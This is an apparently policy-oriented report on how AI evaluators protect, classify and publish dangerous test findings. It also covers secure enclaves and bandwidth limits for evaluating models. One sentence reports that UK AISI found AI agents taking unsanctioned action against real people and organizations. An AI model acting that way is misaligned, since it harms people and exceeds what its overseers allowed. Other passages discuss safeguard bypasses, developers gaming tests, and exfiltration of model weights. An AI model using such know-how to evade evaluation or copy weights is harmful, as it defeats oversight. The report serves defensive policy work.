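Unlike the American Exemption 7(F), Section 38 protects people's safety without a law-enforcement condition. The public-interest test is unlikely to be much of an obstacle to withholding instructions that could kill people. It might matter more for a general description of a flaw that the developer has been slow to fix, since the public has an interest in knowing about the delay.

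A developer is in a weaker position to contest the release of its information in Britain than in the United States. Official guidance encourages departments to consult companies before releasing their information, but the Freedom of Information Act gives a company no right to be warned or to appeal to the Information Commissioner, who reviews departments' decisions. The company would have to go to court, perhaps for breach of confidence, and it might not hear about the request in time. It would therefore be sensible for a developer's agreement with UK AISI to require advance notice.

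The staff are subject to the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to disclose certain kinds of information without authority, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. These include information whose disclosure results in a crime or would be likely to. A working method for getting weapons advice out of a model could well qualify, even if a staff member discovered it, because the act covers whatever people hold by virtue of their position.

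The 1989 act does much less to help a developer if a UK AISI employee passes its training recipe to a British rival. Unless the recipe also concerned something like defense, the developer would have to rely mainly on civil law. If the recipe went to a foreign government instead, the National Security Act 2023 would apply. It makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison, compared with one year under the American Trade Secrets Act.

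### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The summaries, the incident reports and reports from employees who raise concerns under the law are all exempt from the California Public Records Act. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them.

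California can pass incident reports on to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and public safety. Unlike the secrecy rule for Form PF, California's exemption from disclosure does not apply to copies held by a federal agency, so FOIA would determine whether those copies could be released.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish documents about their safety practices. They can redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A developer can therefore withhold a way to bypass its safeguards because publishing it would be dangerous, even if it isn't a trade secret.

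New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, it lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and public safety. New York's freedom-of-information law already exempts records that could endanger someone's life or safety, and that exemption would suit any hazardous findings the new office might produce.

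Illinois's SB 315 adds independent auditors. An auditor must see the unredacted text to check whether a developer's redactions are justified, so it may hold more sensitive material than the state does. Public-records law doesn't normally cover the files of a private auditor hired by a developer, unless a copy goes to the state. The public therefore can't normally use that law to get the files, but the audit contract has to provide much of their protection from the auditor's own staff and from hackers.

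### Protection for the assessor's own dangerous findings

The table covers a case in which officials have found a way to get weapons instructions out of a model and someone then requests the record of that finding. This case is mostly hypothetical for the three states, because they do not yet run tests that could produce such a finding.

| Regime | Would the finding be protected? | By which rule? | For how long? |
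|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if release would undermine public security | Article 4(1)(a) of Regulation 1049/2001, with support from Article 78 of the AI Act | As long as the content justifies it, normally up to 30 years; longer for certain classified documents |
| UK | Very probably | Sections 24 and 38 of the Freedom of Information Act, after a public-interest test; section 23 without one if a security body took part | No fixed limit |
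| California | Probably, but SB 53's own exemption covers reports that others send in | The Public Records Act's general exemption, if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure | No fixed limit |
| New York | Probably | The exemption in the state's freedom-of-information law for records that could endanger life or safety | No fixed limit |
| Illinois | Uncertain | Possibly the exemption in the state's freedom-of-information law for assessments of vulnerability to attack | Probably as long as release would expose the weakness |

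## How dangerous test results are classified, shared and published

An assessor that finds a way around a model's safeguards has to describe it to the developer so the developer can fix it. The assessor may also have to warn other developers, allied governments and the agencies that would respond to an attack. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the assessor has to decide how much to tell each recipient. That depends mainly on how much the finding would help an attacker.

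### Which findings help an attacker most

Of the test results an assessor could publish, an overall score usually helps an attacker least. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published scores for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A criminal could use these figures to choose a model, but would not learn from them how to carry out any of the steps.

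A list of the tasks a model passed is more useful because it shows what to rely on the model for. The Kimi K3 report contains a mild version of such a list, showing how far each model got in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target's machine, while the best models reached it for about 20 flaws. These results come from a public benchmark, so publishing them probably did little harm. A similar list for the steps in making a weapon would be much more sensitive.

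The method that drew out a capability, such as a way of wording requests, is even more dangerous, because anyone with access to the model can reuse it for questions the evaluators never asked. Fixing the flaw it exploits usually stops this, but if the developer has released the weights, nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

A transcript with usable dangerous content generally ranks as the most sensitive kind of result. Anyone who has it can use the content without the model, even after the developer fixes the model. The transcript normally also reveals the method used to get the content. But models make mistakes, and an alarming transcript may contain instructions that don't work, so an expert has to read it before anyone can rank it. A method that works on every leading model may also be more harmful than a single dangerous answer.

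### What officials can classify

Classification gives a dangerous finding the strongest general protection. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for it:

1. An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision. The president, the vice president and designated agency heads have this authority, and they can delegate it in writing to other officials.
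2. The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information belongs to a listed category. The categories include weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems, and scientific matters that relate to national security.
4. The official concludes that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can describe the damage.

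The classification level, from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret, depends on the damage expected from disclosure. Information must stay unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Classification normally lasts 10 years and can last 25, or longer for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

A CAISI evaluator probably lacks the authority to classify anything. An evaluator who thinks a transcript should be classified must protect it as if it were and promptly send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide. The period of access under Executive Order 14409 is also 30 days, so the developer might release the model to its partners before the agency decides whether to classify the transcript.

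The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This would not stop them from classifying weapons instructions, but it might keep them from classifying a general discovery about AI, such as the finding that a little extra training can restore abilities a model seemed to have lost. The order also forbids classifying information to hide mistakes, spare an organization embarrassment or restrain competition, so officials can't classify a developer's bad score just because the developer wants it kept secret.

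Because of the second condition, a developer's own test result usually stays unclassified. If the developer runs the same test on its own model and gets the same result as the government, the government did not produce the developer's result and doesn't control it. The developer may then be free to publish what the government treats as Secret, unless another law, such as export controls, prevents it. This changes if the government hired the developer to run the test.

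Ownership of test logs is less clear. When CAISI tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have a copy of a transcript that an official later classifies. The government wrote half of that conversation, so it has a reasonable claim to the log. The developer could then have a classified record on an ordinary computer that its uncleared staff can read. CAISI and the developer should agree in advance who owns the logs and who deletes them.

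### Restricted data and controlled unclassified information

A separate, stricter law covers information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and similar material, and the use of such material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. No official has to decide that a particular document is secret. The definition doesn't require the government to own or control the data, and the Energy Department says it can cover information that private people generate.

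In 1979, the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author said he had used only unclassified sources, but a federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the law to be used this way.

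A developer that tests its own model on nuclear questions risks creating restricted data, which it doesn't risk with chemistry or hacking. If the model produced a correct and still secret detail of a weapon's design, the transcript might be restricted data as soon as the model wrote it. The developer's staff might not notice, because people without clearances don't know which details are secret.

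Controlled unclassified information is a much weaker label. Agencies use it for unclassified material that an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows them to protect. CAISI could apply it to a developer's memo about its model's architecture, because the Trade Secrets Act protects the contents. To apply it to a bypass that its own staff had discovered, CAISI would first have to find a rule that covers that kind of information.

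| | Classified under Executive Order 13526 | Restricted data | Controlled unclassified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it covers? | An official with classification authority | Congress, through the definition; the Energy Department leads in deciding what to remove | Agency staff, within categories that other rules create |
| Can it cover a result that a developer produced alone? | Normally no | Yes, in the Energy Department's view | Not the developer's own copy |
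| Do readers need a clearance? | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, with rare exceptions | No, but they need a lawful government purpose |
| Is it exempt from FOIA? | Yes, under Exemption 1 | Yes, under Exemption 3 | Only if one of the exemptions applies anyway |

### The exemption for dangerous pathogens

In biology, federal law protects some unclassified records regardless of their commercial value. Laboratories that work with select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list, must register with the government. A 2002 law, now at 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), bars certain agencies from releasing some of the resulting records under FOIA, including registration documents, reports of thefts and accidental releases, and descriptions of how a particular laboratory keeps intruders out.

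Two features of the law would suit AI testing. First, it lets an agency withhold passages of the government's own inspection reports that would identify a laboratory or its pathogens, if the agency determines that releasing them would endanger public health or safety. CAISI's own discoveries need this kind of protection, which Exemption 4 doesn't give them. Second, when a covered agency passes the records to another agency, the ban on releasing them under FOIA applies to the receiving agency too.

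However, the law protects information about laboratories and doesn't make their scientific results secret. A similar law for AI would have to list different records, such as working methods of bypassing safeguards, transcripts with usable weapons content, and descriptions of how developers guard their model weights. Congress should leave test scores off the list, because an agency could otherwise hide a whole evaluation to protect a few paragraphs.

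### The dispute over the bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups showed that H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, could become transmissible through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish them.

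The board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended in late 2011 that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government wanted to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, for instance to recognize dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but nobody had a working system for choosing those people and binding them to secrecy. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up in time, and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

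The board met again in March to consider revised versions and new information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license, which it granted. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

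The board first planned to publish the conclusion and send the method only to people who could use it for defense, much like what many people want AI assessors to do. The plan failed largely because there was no system for sharing the method with only those people. An AI assessor is in a better position because there are far fewer leading AI developers than flu laboratories, and the assessor already has agreements with several of those developers. It can also decide what to publish before any journal has a copy. But it would have to set up a private channel for sharing methods before it finds something dangerous.

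### Reaching people without clearances

The engineers who could fix a problem may not be allowed to read a classified finding about it. To read classified information, a person must normally have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The US government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals.

The agencies can arrange clearances for a few of the developer's staff, but that takes time, and the cleared employees can't repeat what they learn to their colleagues. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head can authorize disclosure to someone without a clearance. Under Executive Order 13526, officials must also put classified passages in a separate addendum where practicable, or write a version with the lowest classification possible. If a test reveals a flaw in a safeguard, the agencies could send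 the developer an unclassified prompt that triggers the same flaw on a harmless subject. The engineers could then fix the safeguard without learning what the model had revealed about weapons.

Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore never learn how the NSA rated its model, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. It also can't opt out of the rating, because only the order's access framework is voluntary and the NSA can test any model already on sale.

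Sharing with other governments is uncertain too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be "trusted partners" with early access to models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Information that foreign governments send to the United States is well protected, because Executive Order 13526 presumes that its unauthorized disclosure damages national security. A finding that UK AISI sent to Washington in confidence would therefore be easier to classify than one of CAISI's own findings.

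### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has helped a developer without telling it nuclear secrets. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top secret environment in April 2024. NNSA experts tried to get the models to reveal dangerous nuclear information.

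Anthropic wanted a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Building it in the usual way would have required the NNSA to share examples of dangerous nuclear questions and Anthropic to share what Claude's users were asking. Neither would share that much because, as Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains, the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

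The NNSA and Anthropic exchanged substitutes instead. During a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It gave Anthropic the list and some example prompts. Anthropic used these to generate artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

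| Who | What it shared | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Warning signs, example prompts, and verdicts on the classifier's labels | Classified nuclear information |
| Anthropic | Artificial prompts and the labels its classifier gave them | Users' real conversations |

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts concerned weapons, because the 5.2 percent of weapons prompts it missed account for all of the 3.8 percent of labels that were wrong (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). A set of 300 prompts would then contain only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 80 right.

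That uncertainty matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless. If a million students and engineers asked such questions, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real bomb-makers. Anthropic had begun using the classifier on real traffic by August 2025. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says early data suggested it worked well there too, and that the company would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

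The arrangement worked because someone can recognize a worrying question without knowing the answer. But Anthropic had to trust the list without fully seeing the reasons behind it, and it had no way of knowing what the NNSA had left out. The approach may also be harder to apply to hacking, where the developer's staff may know as much as the government's and attackers and defenders often ask the same questions.

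### What the assessors publish

UK AISI publishes summaries that show roughly how capable models are but not how to repeat what the models did. It sorts its narrow hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty and has published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It reports separately on longer attacks in simulated networks. It has also disclosed that, during one of its own routine tests, it found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

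CAISI used to publish similar reports. In late 2024, under its old name, it and its British counterpart published joint results for two named American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It later published evaluations of DeepSeek's models that identified security flaws. Senator Budd's office credited these findings with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

In June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. According to the Hindustan Times version, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI was still testing models internally, and the White House had also told it to take down its May announcement about working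 with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The report relies on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the halt as part of a struggle for control of model testing.

The halt was not complete, since the Kimi K3 report came out six weeks later. It names the Chinese models but refers to the strongest American ones only as a group. Perhaps the White House allowed an exception for foreign models, or for joint work with Britain. In October, FedScoop reported overall results from the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the center. The best models answered about 67 percent of the questions correctly. But Scale published that research itself, and in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its own. On this evidence, the US government has made more information public about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of the American models people use at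 work.

### The case for secrecy and the objections

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* gives the main reason for keeping the tests secret, which is that detailed hacking benchmarks could help people evaluate or improve their own attack tools. Publication can also spoil the test questions and point thieves to a valuable model.

These are good reasons to hide questions, methods and some transcripts, but weaker reasons to hide a score for a model already on sale, and they hardly apply to the rules of the process. Yet CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of reviews under Executive Order 14409, or even confirm that a company took part. Campus Technology points out that customers won't know which tests a model went through, what counted as passing or how it compares with other models.

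On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The government cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak, a limited way around the models' safeguards. It lifted the last restrictions on June 30. The government may have had good reasons, but because the finding was secret, outsiders couldn't judge whether the flaw was serious enough to justify the order.

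A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3 recounts this episode. Five Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand signed it and asked how the administration distinguishes between an isolated jailbreak, a vulnerability that a developer can repair, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could contest a decision. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

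The senators did not mention the halt to CAISI's reports. Ted Budd, a Republican, had objected to it in June and asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI and the NSA could work together. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, called on the government to release the framework. They accepted that it might need to withhold some parts, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

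Researchers worry that nobody can catch the government's mistakes. Publishing the scores would provide only part of the outside check that the Federation of American Scientists wants. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test can record a flight booking as correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way. To find such an error, a checker has to read every step, but the government has good reason to keep the steps of a weapons test secret.

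The federally funded research centers that the federation wants to use as checkers could fill this gap. They already have secure facilities, and their funding doesn't depend on the developers whose models they would assess. The reviews would take longer and more people would see the transcripts, but a mistaken finding can shut a model down for weeks, so the extra check seems worthwhile.

### Releasing findings in tiers

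Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, has proposed a sensible dividing line. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She wants yearly statistics on reviews and a prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever one leads to a restriction. An assessor could combine her proposal with the ranking of findings by hazard:

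| Finding | Public | Developer of the model | Cleared officials and outside checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended | Yes, once the model is public | Yes | Yes |
| Overall score | Yes, with a description of the kind of test and the margin of error | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks passed | Totals for broad types of task | A fuller breakdown, without the unpublished questions | Full list |
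| Method that drew out the capability | A general description after the developer fixes the flaw | Immediately, for the staff who will fix it | Full method |
| Transcript with usable content | No | Only the passages needed for the repair, with the dangerous content removed | Full transcript, for the few who need it |

The public would have to wait for most of this until the model's release, because even the existence of an unreleased model can be a trade secret. A restriction on a model already in use would need an immediate explanation. For the June order, the government could have announced that it had found a limited bypass, named the broad type of harm and said whether a repair was possible, without describing the method.

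If an attack method works on several companies' models, the assessor should tell all of those companies at about the same time. Otherwise the first company's fix, or a careless post about it, might alert attackers to a flaw that its rivals' models still have. Before sharing the method, the assessor would have to remove anything that reveals how the first company built its model. If an affected model has open weights, the method may have to stay secret for much longer, because the developer can't fix every copy of the model.

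The assessor also has to check the releases as a set, since disclosures that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, a general description of a flaw, a list of affected models and a note on which developers haven't fixed it might lead an attacker to the weakest model. Executive Order 13526 addresses this risk by allowing officials to classify a compilation that reveals more than its separate parts.

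Material in the middle column is the hardest to protect under American law. If officials classify a bypass, most of the engineers who need to read about it can't, but if they don't, CAISI's copy may be open to a FOIA request. Congress could add a FOIA exemption for working methods and usable content only, modeled on the one for select agents.

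## Evaluation environments that limit what the assessor can take away

Secrecy laws protect the information an assessor holds, but the technical set-up of a test determines what the assessor receives and could therefore leak. If evaluators query a model on the developer's servers and take away only a table of scores, a hacker who later breaks into the government's computers won't find the model's weights there.

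### Four ways to run a test

Assessors usually work by remote access, sending prompts over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers, but the developer can read every prompt. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this promise or could verify it. A remote interface also supports only the tests the developer built it for. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, warns that a company could refuse any other test because of the cost.

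Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's premises and systems. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to allow this. The evaluators can examine the model's internal states and read confidential documents without taking copies. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, background checks, special rooms for reading documents, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices, but these don't stop evaluators from remembering what they saw.

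Placing a copy of the model in a government or classified facility gives the assessor the most freedom and the developer the least protection. The assessor needs the developer's software for running the model as well as the weights, so a thief could steal a complete working system. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to keep its own test questions secret.

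The newest option is a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware keeps data encrypted while a program is using it and can prove which program is running. The developer loads the model's weights, the assessor loads the test questions, and neither can see what the other loaded.

| | Where are the weights? | Who can see the prompts and answers? | Which tests are possible? | What is most likely to leak? |
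|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | On the developer's servers | Both sides | Questions and answers, plus whatever else the interface supports | Test questions, to the developer; dangerous answers, from either side |
| Embedded evaluators | On the developer's servers | The evaluators and normally the developer | Nearly all, if the developer agrees | What the evaluators remember; test questions |
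| Copy in a government facility | On the assessor's computers | The assessor | All that its computers can handle | Anything, including the weights |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted inside the enclave | Whoever the two sides have agreed on | Fixed sets of questions, and in trials some examination of internal states | Whatever the agreed output contains; anything, if the enclave has a serious flaw |

An enclave can be housed in the developer's data center, in a government building or at a cloud company. The location matters because the owner of the building has physical access to the hardware.

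### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues call the difficulty a mutual privacy problem. By their definition, there is a privacy problem when the evaluator needs some information that the model's owner wants to keep from it. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs some information that the evaluator wants to hide.

The first overlap arises because an evaluator might need a model's internal states, which the developer might want to hide. The second arises because the developer needs assurance that the evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and guarding its secrets. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch them work, which reveals the test questions even though the developer doesn't need them.

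An assessor hides its questions mainly to keep them out of training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it tested. A developer that knows the scoring method can also improve the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the cars' pollution controls properly only during them. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need software to detect one.

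The main counterargument is that developers know their models best. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access and better information. An assessor could also run its hidden test first, then show the developer part of the method so the developer could suggest what the test had missed.

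### How a test runs inside an enclave

Suppose an assessor has 1,000 secret chemistry questions and a developer has an unreleased model. An enclave test would go roughly as follows, based on the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe:

1. **Both sides approve the code.** They agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions and releases certain results. Each side can write its part using a fake model or fake questions that the other supplies.
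2. **One side starts the enclave.** It rents a suitable machine and loads the agreed software. The only special power it gets is the ability to switch the machine off.
3. **The hardware proves what is running.** As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. This signed report is called an attestation.
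4. **Both sides check the report.** They compare the hashes with the ones they expect, which they can calculate by rebuilding the software from its public source code. Each side also supplies a random number for the report to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. **Each side releases its secrets.** The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses it to set up an encrypted channel that only this enclave can read, then sends the weights or the questions. A side that sent encrypted files earlier can now release the key to them. If a hash is wrong, neither side sends anything.
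6. **The test runs.** The chip encrypts the contents of the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company's staff can't read the weights or the questions there.
7. **Only the agreed output leaves.** It goes to one side or both, as they arranged. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The first step is hard because the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and so may the assessor's code for grading the answers. Each side would then have to approve a program that it can't fully read. Trask, Messing and colleagues let either side hide parts of its code if those parts use only basic operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. No operation on the list can open a network connection, so the hidden code can't send the test questions to the developer directly.

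Dishonest grading code could still hide information in output that the two sides have agreed to release. If the assessor receives 1,000 long answers, for example, the code could slip details of the model's design into them. The two sides therefore have to limit the size and format of the output as well as the operations the code can perform.

The attestation can also help the assessor check which model it is testing. The enclave can show only that the weights match a fingerprint the developer supplied, although McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, say auditors can be sure they have the correct weights. To find out whether customers get the same model, the assessor would need a matching proof from the public service.

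### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data without seeing it, ran the first pilot in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced UK AISI's questions. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result. The evaluators could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

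CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on March 27, 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to evaluate AI when the models, data or test questions have to stay confidential, and that the work will inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives national security as one reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, so the first results may have little to do with weapons tests. It includes no pilot results.

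The first pilot with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before, covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

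| Pilot | Model | What it tested | Did it protect real secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Whether two organizations could approve and run a joint test | No |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters, open weights | Whether auditors could examine internal states in an enclave | No |
| Google, AVERI and MLCommons, 2026; Google and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Answers to unpublished prompts | Yes, on both sides |

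Only the Pour Demain trial used a model of frontier size, and anyone can download that model. Google calls its pilot the first of a "frontier-class" proprietary model, which is generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview of the model to June 17, 2025, so it was more than a year old when Google announced the pilot. It also ran on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model that fits in that memory has no more than about 80 billion parameters. (A developer that wants to keep a model's size secret should note how much the choice of hardware gives away.)

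Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. This claim requires more trust in Google than the name "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. According to the technical paper, removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect everything in the enclave. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system and get identical hashes. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect all the code and accepted the arrangement.

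The pilot probably still made it very unlikely that the prompts would accidentally enter Google's training data, which is an important risk. But an assessor that suspects a developer of cheating would want someone other than the developer to run the computers and verify the attestation. OpenMined says the 2024 pilot had not yet protected actual confidential assets. The 2026 pilot did, but for a fairly weak model, and with one of the two parties running much of the system.

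### Proving a result to outsiders

An enclave can also let people who took no part in a test check its result. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor and the developer load the model, the audit code and the questions into secure hardware, which runs the benchmark and signs the results. A public registry then lets users verify that the model they are using passed the audit. The prototype used Llama 3.1, whose weights are public.

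A zero-knowledge proof can do something similar using mathematics instead of secure hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that prevents the developer from switching to different weights later. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. The assessor can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. This would catch a developer that submitted a safer version for testing than the one it sold, provided that answers from the public service also came with proofs for the same commitment.

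However, Bucknall and colleagues point out that two such designs from 2024 let the developer see the whole audit, so they don't hide the test questions from the developer. The proofs also take much more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must probably become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at large scale. OpenMined's infrastructure draws on both methods, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025).

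### Limiting how fast data can leave

A simpler protection is to put the model behind a slow connection. Suppose it has one trillion parameters and stores each as one byte, or 8 bits. The weights then come to 8 trillion bits. Dividing this by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief would need to copy them:

- At 1 megabit (one million bits) per second, copying takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.
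- At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, copying takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

The slow connection gives the security staff 93 days to notice an unusual flow of data before a thief has copied all the weights, while the fast one gives them minutes at most. But even on the slow connection, a thief who copied continuously for the 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 would get almost a third of the weights. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which usually makes a model only slightly worse, would cut the time for a full copy to about 46 days.

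Lowering the connection's limit to about 31,000 bits per second would keep the thief to 1 percent of the weights in 30 days. That is still nearly 4,000 characters of text per second, enough for many conversations with the model at once.

But the limit has to cover every route by which data can leave. Ten separate connections at 1 megabit per second would cut the copying time to about nine days. The weights in this example also fit on a one-terabyte drive, so a network limit would not stop someone who can plug in a drive and walk out with it.

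Even a perfect limit protects only things that are large. The table shows how long smaller secrets would take to leave, counting 8 bits for each character:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 8 trillion bits | 93 days |
| 1,000 answers of 3,000 characters each | 24 million bits | 24 seconds |
| A ten-page description of the model's architecture | 240,000 bits | A quarter of a second |
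| A 500-character prompt that bypasses the safeguards | 4,000 bits | Four thousandths of a second |

A data limit works well against theft of the weights but badly against nearly everything else an assessor might leak. A single answer can contain weapons instructions, a few sentences can describe how a developer combined its training data, and an evaluator can remember either. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. CAISI has agreements with five competing developers, so it should worry about this more than most assessors.

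### Internal states, fine-tuning and agents

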